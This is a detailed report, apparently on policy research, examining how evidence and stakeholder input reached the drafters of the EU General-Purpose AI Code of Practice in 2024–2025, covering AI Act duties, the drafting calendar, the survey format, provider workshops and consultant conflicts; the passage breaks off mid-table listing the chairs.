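# Research inputs to the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

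## What the Code is and why its drafters needed research

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, starting in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, chose the experts and organised their work. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

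The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models. Farrell and Emborg (2025), two policy researchers who wrote a guide to the Code, count twelve commitments, ten of them in the safety and security chapter, and estimate that this chapter affects 5 to 15 companies worldwide. The law gave the drafters less guidance for this chapter than for the other two.

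### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition, places four duties on providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the training content using a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

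The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, the July 2024 invitation to join the drafting, explains that regulators presume a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

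For these models, Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, adds four more duties, and each leaves a large question open:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and this must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article names no protocol and no tool. Nor does it settle whether the provider's own staff may do all the testing.
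- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with their sources. The article contains no list of such risks and no point at which a risk becomes too high.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no number of days attached.
- It must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Adequate against whom, a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service, the article leaves open.

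EU technology law commonly uses general wording of this kind. A benchmark written into a statute in 2024 could easily have been obsolete before the duty applied. The European Parliament's research service explains in its briefing on the Code (EPRS, 2025) that the Act sets high-level obligations, which different technical means can meet, and the Code offers guidance on those means.

This flexibility left someone else to supply the content. "State of the art" means the best current practice, and in 2024 no rulebook set out what that was. To turn the phrase into a commitment, drafters had to find out what researchers knew about testing models, what the leading companies already did, and how far the two differed. They had to do the same for the list of risks and the level of security. The final safety and security chapter itself holds signatories to the state of the art, and in April 2026, nine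 months after its publication, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, were still working on how to establish what that is.

### Why lawmakers chose a code

EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, for a technical standard, and their committees negotiate it by consensus. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. According to Farrell and Emborg, this process usually takes up to three years, and longer for highly technical subjects, but the duties for general-purpose models were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. No harmonised standard for these models existed, and the Commission had not requested one.

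The idea of using a code came late in the negotiations. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each drafted some, but neither text provided for codes of practice. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper objecting to binding "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the term then used for the most general models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", possibly followed by European standards. Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission then added codes of practice to the Act in the final round of talks. The three governments' paper probably influenced that decision, but this is an inference from timing and content because the talks left no public record.

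The resulting arrangement was more closely supervised than the three governments' phrase suggests. Under Article 56, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes of practice and must aim to ensure that they cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The required topics include the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, and the measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. The codes must also take international approaches into account, and the AI Office's call gives as its example the code of conduct for advanced AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process. Article 56 ranks providers above other contributors. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up", whereas civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The article does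 not require the drafters to consult the scientific literature or to give reasons for departing from it.

The article also set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which left nine months for the work. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose its own common rules, which gave providers a reason to cooperate.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, compares the process to standardisation under looser rules, since it had no formal mandate and no established standards body to run it. A standards committee has to reach consensus. The call asked participants in the Code to look for common ground, but the chairs didn't have to reach it and could keep a measure that many participants disliked. A chair persuaded by research therefore had more room to act on it than the convenor of a standards committee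 would have.

Lawmakers meant the Code as a stopgap, but it may last for years. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that the Commission was delaying the standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. If so, choices the chairs made in a few months, with the evidence available at the time, will govern the testing of these models for about five years.

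### What signing gives a provider

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still judges each case. The Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Articles 53 and 55 grant a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow harmonised standards. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) both wrongly state that following the Code also brings this presumption. A code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the regulator can still reject that argument.

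Signing still brings considerable practical benefits. According to Farrell and Emborg, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, will trust them more, and may count the commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and can expect more requests for information and demands for more detail. Twenty-six companies signed at the outset, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature on the condition that it demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

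Only an "approved" code has these effects, and the Act was unclear about who approves it. On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments that found the Code adequate, and the Commission treated these as sufficient. The original Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, a term the Act never defined. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplified these rules with effect from 27 July 2026. It makes the Commission alone responsible for assessing adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and removes the clause on general validity.

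The Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect six days later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Code's wording now bears on actual investigations, after a first year in which the Code relied largely on trust.

### The four working groups

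The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups, each with its own chairs, and its call set out their remits:

- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, meaning the documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content that Article 53 requires.
- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, including the list of risks (for which the AI Office was to supply a first proposal), model evaluation and adversarial testing.
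- Working Group 3 dealt with technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity for the model and its hardware.
- Working Group 4 dealt with risk management inside the company, including its internal policies and the reporting of serious incidents.

The final Code is organized differently from the working groups. Working Group 1's subjects became two chapters, and those of the other three groups merged into one chapter on safety and security. A measure in that chapter can therefore draw on the work of several groups, which makes it harder to tell whose reading informed it.

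### How to tell whether research shaped a draft

Many people wrote about AI risk while the chairs were drafting the Code, and many of them would like to have influenced it. A paper's resemblance to a measure in the Code is weak evidence of influence by itself, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades, from strong to weak.

The strongest evidence that a source influenced a measure is a citation in the draft itself to the paper, company policy or public code on which the measure draws. The chairs can add a citation to support a choice they had already made, but it does establish that they had the document and thought it relevant. The citation has to be specific, because a general credit could apply to almost any paper on the subject. For example, in the third draft, excerpted in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs say that the "evolving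 literature on AI governance" continues to inform them, alongside international approaches, industry practice and the experience of participants.

A match in wording or numbers is weaker evidence of a paper's influence than a named source. If a paper proposes an unusual threshold and the next draft contains the same figure, coincidence is unlikely, and the more unusual the detail, the stronger the evidence. Another source is harder to rule out. The paper and the draft may both have borrowed from a company's published safety policy, or a provider may have suggested the wording to the chairs in a workshop. The AI Office, which gave the chairs legal advice throughout, could also have been the source. A match is stronger evidence if the detail was missing from the previous draft and the paper was published between the two drafts.

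The fact that a chair of the Code also wrote a paper is weaker evidence that the paper influenced the Code. Several chairs came from research on AI safety and governance, and some of their publications bore directly on the questions before them. The chairs knew their own papers, but authorship does not show whether they argued for the papers' conclusions, or whether those arguments survived scrutiny by colleagues, providers and the Commission's lawyers.

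The weakest grade is availability, which means the research was public before the deadline for comments on a draft, so the chairs could have read it. Thousands of documents meet that test. Dates are much more useful for ruling out influence. A study first published after 10 July 2025 did not shape the Code in its published form, although a chair may have received a manuscript from its authors months earlier.

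Most claims about which research influenced the Code rest on the lower grades of evidence, because the drafting left few public traces. The chairs are best able to say which paper changed a paragraph, but they all signed a confidentiality declaration. It forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

The public record of what participants said is also thin. The AI Office's call provided for minutes of the chairs' workshops with providers, but only other participants were to receive them. Its section on transparency covers participants' names and does not promise to publish their written comments on the drafts. To match a comment to a change in the text, an outsider depends on organisations that published their own submissions. These submissions are unlikely to be a fair sample, since an organisation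 has more reason to publish advice it is proud of or believes the chairs took.

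## The drafting calendar and the time each round left for evidence

Participants could formally submit evidence only while comments were open, so the drafting calendar limited which research could reach the chairs in time. In July 2024, the European Commission (2024) planned a kick-off meeting in September, three drafting rounds with two weeks for written comments, and a closing meeting in April 2025. The chairs kept to three drafts, but the final text came out more than two months late.

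The table shows how many days participants had to comment in each round and how many days then passed before the next text came out.

| Round | Comments open | Days for participants | Submissions | Next text | Days for drafters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation (no draft yet) | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | 50 | 427 | First draft, 14 November 2024 | 57 |
| First draft | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 21 |
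| Second draft | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 to 30 March 2025 | 19 | no separate figure | Final text, 10 July 2025 | 102 |

The final text came 238 days after the first draft, and comments were open on 60 of those days. The second round lasted 27 days, including Christmas and New Year, which left participants about 16 working days, compared with 10 in the first round and 13 in the third.

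The AI Office gave no separate count of responses to the third draft, only a total that included them. Its closing letter to participants, reproduced in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a post by the picture agency association CEPIC, reports more than 1,600 responses "across three drafting iterations". Participants sent at least 480 responses to the third draft if that total includes the consultation, and more than 900 if it doesn't.

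### From the consultation to the first draft

The consultation took place mostly in August. In a background note, the European Commission (2024) invited anyone with relevant expertise, including academics, to answer. The first deadline was 10 September. According to Euronews' *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024), a group of trade associations asked for at least two more weeks because six weeks in the summer recess were too few. The new deadline was 18 September, eight days after the first, according to *Joint Industry Request to Extend Deadline for Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024) from EuroISPA, an association of internet service providers that signed the request. Anyone who also wanted to comment on the drafts had to apply separately by 25 August.

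Respondents had no draft to react to, so they answered the AI Office's questions. A researcher could submit a paper on model testing at this stage, but could only guess which measure it might support.

*The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September, where the AI Office presented initial results from the consultation. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament research service briefing by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), dates the start of drafting to July 2024, when the AI Office opened its call for participants. But the chairs write that their work began in October. They therefore had about six weeks to draft this round, less than the 57 days in the table.

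The European Commission published the first draft late, on 14 November 2024. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) had announced the draft for the week of 4 November. The Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is 36 pages long and has 22 measures, some with sub-measures. In their opening statement, the chairs call it "light in detail". They explain that they wanted agreement on the structure first, that they would settle details last to reflect the latest developments, and that there had been "insufficient time" to produce detailed proposals. The draft lacked most of the key performance indicators (KPIs), which were to show whether a provider had met a sub-measure. The chairs included open questions for participants where they were undecided.

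Much was still undecided in the first draft, so researchers had more chance of changing the Code then than later, but the deadline of noon on 28 November made this difficult. The four working groups discussed the draft from 18 to 21 November and the plenary met on 22 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). A participant who waited for those meetings to learn what the chairs wanted had six days left to write up their evidence.

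### Three weeks to write the second draft

The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second draft 21 days after the deadline for comments. Reading them all in that time would have meant about 17 a day, including weekends, while writing the new text. The chairs were unpaid, and most had university posts. In the same three weeks, they presented their work to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament, on 10 and 11 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

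The Code grew from 36 pages to 66 in the second draft. The chairs reorganised it into 21 commitments, each with more detailed measures, and added preliminary examples of key performance indicators. They write in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "given the short timeframe" they had focused mainly on clarifications, essential details and proportionality (matching the duties to the size of the risk and of the company). They promised more time to discuss and evaluate the commitments and measures before the third draft, and expected significant changes.

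The chairs also warned participants not to read too much into the second draft. They could still remove suggestions they had included, and where the text had not changed, they wrote, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The second draft is therefore weak evidence of how they judged the research they received in November. If it omits a paper's proposal, the chairs may have rejected the proposal or not yet considered it. The third draft is better evidence of their response, because by then they had had time to consider both rounds of comments.

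Participants could comment on the second draft until 15 January 2025, and the working groups met from 13 to 17 January. The technical measures group and the transparency part of Working Group 1 met before 15 January, and the risk assessment group met that day. The governance group met on 16 January and the copyright part of Working Group 1 on 17 January, after written comments had closed. If a chair asked for evidence at either of those two meetings, participants could not submit it through the survey until March.

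The chairs had strongly encouraged comments on the KPIs, some of which were numerical. This gave researchers who work on measurement a chance to contribute, since a KPI needs a quantity that someone can check. The chance lasted only one round, because the third draft has no KPIs, and in it the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final Code. They had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Anyone who had spent the holidays developing a better indicator had to find another part of the text where the work would fit.

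### The third draft and the long last interval

The Commission had announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, which would have given the chairs 33 days after comments closed. On Friday of that week, its website listed the new date as the end of February or early March, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025). The draft came out on 11 March, 55 days after comments closed.

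The delay gave the chairs three more weeks to read the material they already had. It helped researchers much less, because the survey had closed in January and a team deciding then whether to run another experiment could not have known that the date would move.

The third draft consists of four documents. One contains the preamble, the objectives and all the commitments, and the other three contain the detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The draft has 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The text is longer than the second draft, although the chairs called the structure more streamlined. The safety and security document alone is 61 pages, almost as many as the whole second draft.

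The third draft's opening statement does not make clear whether the chairs gave the measures the fuller consideration they had promised in December. They write that they focused on structure, clarifications, essential details and simplification, which is close to how they had described the second draft, but they also credit the comments with "substantial changes". Only a comparison of individual measures can show how much the content changed. Time was still short. In all three opening statements, the chairs write in almost the same words that they need more time for consultation and deliberation.

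Comments on the third draft closed on Sunday 30 March. The discussions came earlier in the comment window than they had in January. The European Commission's official web page for the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists working group meetings in the week of 17 March and a summary plenary on 28 March. Participants therefore had at least nine days after their working group met to put what they had learned in writing.

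The chairs would then have had 33 days until the legal deadline of 2 May. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described this as the last drafting round and gave May as the expected date for the final Code. MLex's *AI model providers see almost-final draft of EU code of practice* (2025) reported that the last version would bring only relatively minor changes. The gap between the close of comments and the final Code was in fact 102 days, nearly twice as long as the longest of the three earlier gaps between the close of comments and the next draft.

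These 102 days were not a research period, and neither of two accounts of the delay mentions a need for more evidence. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that the Commission had missed the May date because of requests to keep the consultations open longer. *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributed the delay to work on related guidelines and efforts to win over the major companies.

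Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in the three chapters of the final Code. The top level of the text went from 22 measures in the first draft to 21 commitments in the second, 18 in the third and 12 in the final version. The last reduction was entirely in safety and security, which went from 16 commitments to 10. Transparency and copyright kept one commitment each, and the copyright measures went from six to five. These numbers are a poor guide to how demanding the Code is, because the chairs could merge two commitments without removing any duty. The restructuring makes it harder to trace research through the drafts, since a measure may have changed its number, heading and level between one text and the next.

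### What a three-month study could still reach

Suppose a university team reads the open question about how long outside testers need with a model on 14 November 2024, and decides to compare short tests with long ones. Recruiting testers, running the comparison and writing up the results takes the team three months, which is fast for an experiment of this kind.

The first window closes after two weeks, when the team has barely started recruiting. The second closes on 15 January, day 62 of the project, while the tests are still running. The team could submit its study design or some early results by then, but it won't have a finding until it finishes on 14 February, 30 days after the second window closes.

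The team then has to wait 25 days for the third draft. During that time it can post the paper online or email it to a chair, and a chair who reads it could still use it in the third draft. The formal route reopens on 11 March, and the team submits its paper by 30 March. This is its only formal chance to comment, on a draft that the Commission considers nearly finished, and the paper can now influence only the final text.

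The outcome depends heavily on the starting date. If the chairs had first raised the issue in the second draft, on 19 December, the same study would have been ready on 19 March, 11 days before the final comment deadline. If they had first raised it in the third draft, the study would have been ready on 11 June. That was a month before publication but more than ten weeks after the deadline, so the team would have needed a chair willing to read the paper outside the survey.

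A team that began with the open questions of 14 November had 14 days to comment in time for the second draft, 62 days, including Christmas, for the third, and 136 days, or about four and a half months, for the final text. A study that needed six months could not meet any of these deadlines.

A second team that had published a paper on the same question in the spring of 2024 would need only a few days to summarise its results and suggest wording. It could submit the paper to the consultation in September, before the chairs had written anything, and again in each of the three comment windows, when it could fit its argument to the current draft. If the first draft omitted its point, the team could explain in November which measure should change. If the second draft reflected the point only partly, the team could propose a correction in January.

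Chairs with 17 submissions a day to read were also more likely to use a two-page summary with proposed wording than a long paper whose relevance they had to work out. The calendar therefore favoured organisations that already had results and staff who could write comments at short notice. Think tanks, large companies and established research groups fit that description better than a university team starting an experiment. The calendar also favoured topics researchers had already studied by autumn 2024. When the chairs asked about something nobody had tested, they were likely to receive opinions and analogies from other industries.

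Only existing work could inform the first round, because no one could run a serious study in 14 days. The chairs then had 21 days to use what they received. The second round also suited mainly existing work, but it was probably the best opportunity to use that work to change the substance of the Code, because the chairs had put off many decisions and then had 55 days to make them.

The third round left the most room for new evidence. A team that began a three- or four-month study in response to the first draft could finish in time only for this round, and the longest drafting period followed it. But by then the structure was settled and the Commission was aiming for a final text within weeks. Researchers could more easily use a new finding to correct a definition or a number of days in an existing measure than to persuade the chairs to add a commitment.

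## Who could put evidence before the drafters

Participants could give the chairs evidence by filling in a survey on each draft and attending online meetings. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and anyone could ask a chair for a private meeting. Some research did not have to be submitted because the chairs had written it themselves.

Only people and organisations that the European AI Office had admitted could take part in the survey and the meetings. The AI Office addressed its call to model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest in the subject. Academics and other experts had to show relevant expertise but could work anywhere,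 so the many specialists in model testing in Britain and the United States could apply. The AI Office has not said whether it turned anyone away.

Public bodies had separate access. The European Commission invited agencies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose AI models to attend as observers, and the chairs briefed the member states through the AI Board. The AI Office also held workshops for model evaluation specialists.

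Much of what outsiders know about how these channels worked comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published on 30 April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed insiders, some anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies used their access to weaken the Code. Its description of the meetings is more reliable than that conclusion, because hundreds of participants could have corrected a mistake about the format.

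### The written survey

For the first draft, the AI Office put its questions in an online form that fills 57 printed pages. The European Commission accepted one form per stakeholder, so a single contact person in each organisation had to merge the views of colleagues in different working groups. Academics took part in a personal capacity, so five admitted researchers from one department could send five forms, while Google could send one. The extra forms were a small advantage, since the chairs did not have to follow the majority.

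Respondents first rated each measure and sub-measure on a four-step scale. They could say it should be removed entirely, edited substantially or edited lightly, or that it was "close to where it needs to be". The ratings recorded how much change a respondent wanted, but not in which direction. A company that found a testing duty too strict and a researcher who found it too weak would both have chosen substantial editing, and the chairs could tell them apart only by reading their comments.

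Each rating came with separate text boxes for the reasons behind it, suggested improvements and a key performance indicator. Each box held up to 2,000 characters (roughly 330 words) in the transparency and copyright sections, and up to 500 characters (roughly 80 words) in the sections on the list of risks, risk assessment, mitigation and governance.

The total space was almost equal, however. The transparency and copyright sections covered 17 measures and sub-measures, which makes 51 boxes and 102,000 characters. The risk sections covered 65, which makes 195 boxes and 97,500 characters. The AI Office divided the space for the risk sections into smaller boxes, perhaps to keep the reading manageable. This suited respondents with many small edits, such as a company's legal team going through the draft clause by clause, much better than a researcher with one argument that took a page to make.

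Eighty words are enough to report a finding and ask for a change. A team could write, for example, that its testers had found dangerous abilities in the third week that they had missed in the first, and propose a minimum of three weeks. That would leave little space to explain which models it had tested, how many testers took part, or whether anyone had repeated the result, so the chairs could not judge how good the evidence was.

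This character limit applied to some of the hardest questions in the field. The AI Office asked how providers should put "high scientific rigor" into practice, what the gold standard was and when they should deviate from it. It asked what the tiers of severity should be and whether a consensus was forming. It also asked who would make an appropriate outside evaluator, how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry, and how the AI Office could support smaller companies. That last set of questions is about 340 characters long, two-thirds of the length allowed for the answer.

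Respondents could exceed the limit in two ways. Each risk working group's part of the form ended with general questions that allowed 2,000 characters, and respondents could attach documents of up to five pages. But the AI Office warned that it would disregard links, and few research papers are as short as five pages, so a research group had to write a new summary within the 14-day comment window.

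The AI Office also promised to keep the responses confidential. This may have encouraged companies to be frank about their methods and costs, but it prevented participants from checking each other's claims. If a provider wrote that a test would take six months, a researcher who had run it in six weeks could not have seen the claim or corrected it.

From the second draft on, the AI Office collected comments through several forms, including a general one and one for Working Group 2 on risk assessment. The Commission holds about 150 completed Working Group 2 forms on the second draft and about 107 on the third. Researchers who study model testing were therefore competing for attention with far fewer people than the full 1,000 participants.

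### Working-group meetings and plenaries

The European Commission also invited participants to comment at the online meetings on each draft.

Most participants could contribute very little at the meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, a web tool for audience questions, where other participants could upvote them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though insiders said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves, and the meetings had no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, told the investigators that participants could react to speakers only with emojis.

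A few people could get a speaking slot, but the deadline for requesting one could fall before the AI Office had shared the draft to be discussed. In that case, a researcher had to request a slot without knowing whether the draft covered their subject.

Voting works well for identifying widely shared concerns, but it is a poor way to find the most informative comment. A question about copyright or fundamental rights could attract votes from dozens of organisations, while a point about how fine-tuning changes a test result might interest only a few specialists, even if it showed that a measure would not work. This was probably less of a problem in Working Group 2, whose members had chosen the subject, than in the plenaries.

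Participants also found it hard to work together. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Academics probably had the same difficulty, since they took part as individuals and would not have appeared on a list of organisations. Researchers who had each run a small study on the same question could have coordinated their answers only if they knew of each other.

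Pfister Fetz's organisation, the European Writers' Council (2025), published *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* on the day the investigation appeared, calling the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. It had also complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about what it called a "rushed procedure".

Small staffs made these difficulties worse. Corporate Europe Observatory found that many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the entire process. These people had to read each draft, attend the meetings and write the comments, which left little time to look for supporting research.

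### The providers' workshops

Like other participants, providers could use the survey and the meetings, but they also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. By then, other participants had answered the consultation and attended the kick-off meeting but had not had a comparable discussion with the chairs.

Providers held this advantage in later rounds too. The European Commission's calendar lists provider workshops in the week of 20 January 2025 and a fourth round of them in the week of 24 March. Both came a week after the working groups discussed the draft, and in January the deadline for written comments had already passed. Providers could so hear what other participants wanted and then respond directly to the chairs. The other participants had only a summary plenary a few days later, where few of them could speak.

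The workshops also allowed more conversation than the survey, where an academic who filled in an 80-word box could not explain further. The European Commission announced that the chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about the providers' consultation submissions, under the Chatham House rule. This rule lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A provider could describe an unpublished test or explain why a measure would fail in practice, and a chair could ask for details on the spot.

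Only the companies knew how their internal tests worked, how much time they had between the end of training and release, and what a proposed measure would cost them. The chairs needed those facts to write measures that the companies could carry out. But companies have an interest in describing costly measures as unworkable, and the independent researchers who were often best able to challenge such claims were not present.

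The July 2024 call included a promise of minutes, which the European Commission repeated in October, this time for "high-level" minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants did not receive any, although the Commission holds five sets from workshops. If the sources are right, the AI Office failed to pass these on, and participants lost the chance to use them to answer providers' claims while the chairs were still drafting.

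The reported list of companies invited to the workshops had 15 from the United States, nearly half the total. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European developers such as Mistral. About 350 other organisations took part in the Code process without access to the workshops.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber the developers, but the developers had far more opportunity to talk to the chairs.

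*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission has denied giving technology companies more access than others. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statements that the workshops were in addition to the providers' part in the plenary.

The providers' extra access is hard to deny, but there are arguments for it. Article 56(3) of the AI Act gives providers a stronger role than other groups. Only providers had to comply with the resulting duties, and only they could sign the Code, which would have achieved little without signatures. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright part of Working Group 1, says the companies know best how their technology works and what its limits are. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the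 AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

These arguments justify holding the workshops, but not withholding the minutes from other participants. They also do not explain why civil society got a workshop only after the third draft.

### Private meetings and national governments

The chairs were also free to meet anyone who asked. A private meeting had no character limit and no vote on questions, so a researcher could go through a study in detail. But the chairs were unpaid and had to find the time. A researcher who already knew a chair could send an email, while someone without that connection might not have known that a meeting was possible.

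Large companies could use this route easily because they had staff in Brussels for such work. In June 2025, the Tech Policy Press opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticised leading US companies' bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The early access probably mattered more than the meetings, because the last survey had already closed and other participants could neither see the new wording nor comment on it formally.

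Companies also tried to reach the drafters through governments. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to member states, whose representatives sat on the AI Board. The employers' federation BusinessEurope sent one to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. These routes had no comment window, so companies could use them at any point in the process.

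In the passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from company papers, the companies make legal and economic arguments, such as that the draft went beyond the Act or would stifle innovation, but report no tests or studies. The investigators also found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask that discrimination be made an optional risk, a change that the chairs made in the third draft. The request could have reached the chairs through a government, a workshop or the survey, so the match between the request and the draft is poor evidence that any particular channel was effective.

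### The consultants who handled the comments

In its July 2024 call, the European Commission made the chairs responsible for synthesising the submissions. To support the drafting, the AI Office also hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium managed contacts with stakeholders, handled external communications and prepared the meetings. They said it also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

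The chairs had little time to read the comments, so they had good reason to accept help. But a summary can hide the difference between an opinion and a finding. If a consultant writes that three respondents want longer tests, a chair won't learn that one of them has run an experiment on the subject. Outsiders do not know how much technical detail the summaries kept, or how often the chairs went back to the original comments.

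The two campaign groups were more concerned about the consultants' clients. An earlier press report had said that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. The investigators found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French businesses adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and that Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Since April 2024, Intellera has belonged to Accenture, a consulting company that calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS counts Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and in return can join its task forces and give input on its research priorities.

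None of this shows that the consultants slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic politically or democratically. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond. The Commission holds about eight documents on the work, including progress reports and a final report, which might show who summarised what.

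On 4 June 2025, the two groups were due to file a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot issue binding decisions. Kroet reports that they argued the Commission should reject a consultancy with a vested commercial interest. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work, and the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to them.

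The complaint appears to have had no public outcome. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, a Brussels Times article about the Ombudsman's annual report for 2025, lists three ongoing inquiries into AI matters. None is about the consultants, and the only one about the Code deals with the reporting of energy use. The Ombudsman may have closed the complaint or declined to open an inquiry.

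### The chairs and their own research

The chairs brought research with them. The catalogue entry for the third draft, under Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, lists all thirteen as its authors. They divided the work as follows:

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency | Nuria Oliver | Rishi Bommasani |
| 1, copyright | Alexander Peukert | Céline Castets-Renard |
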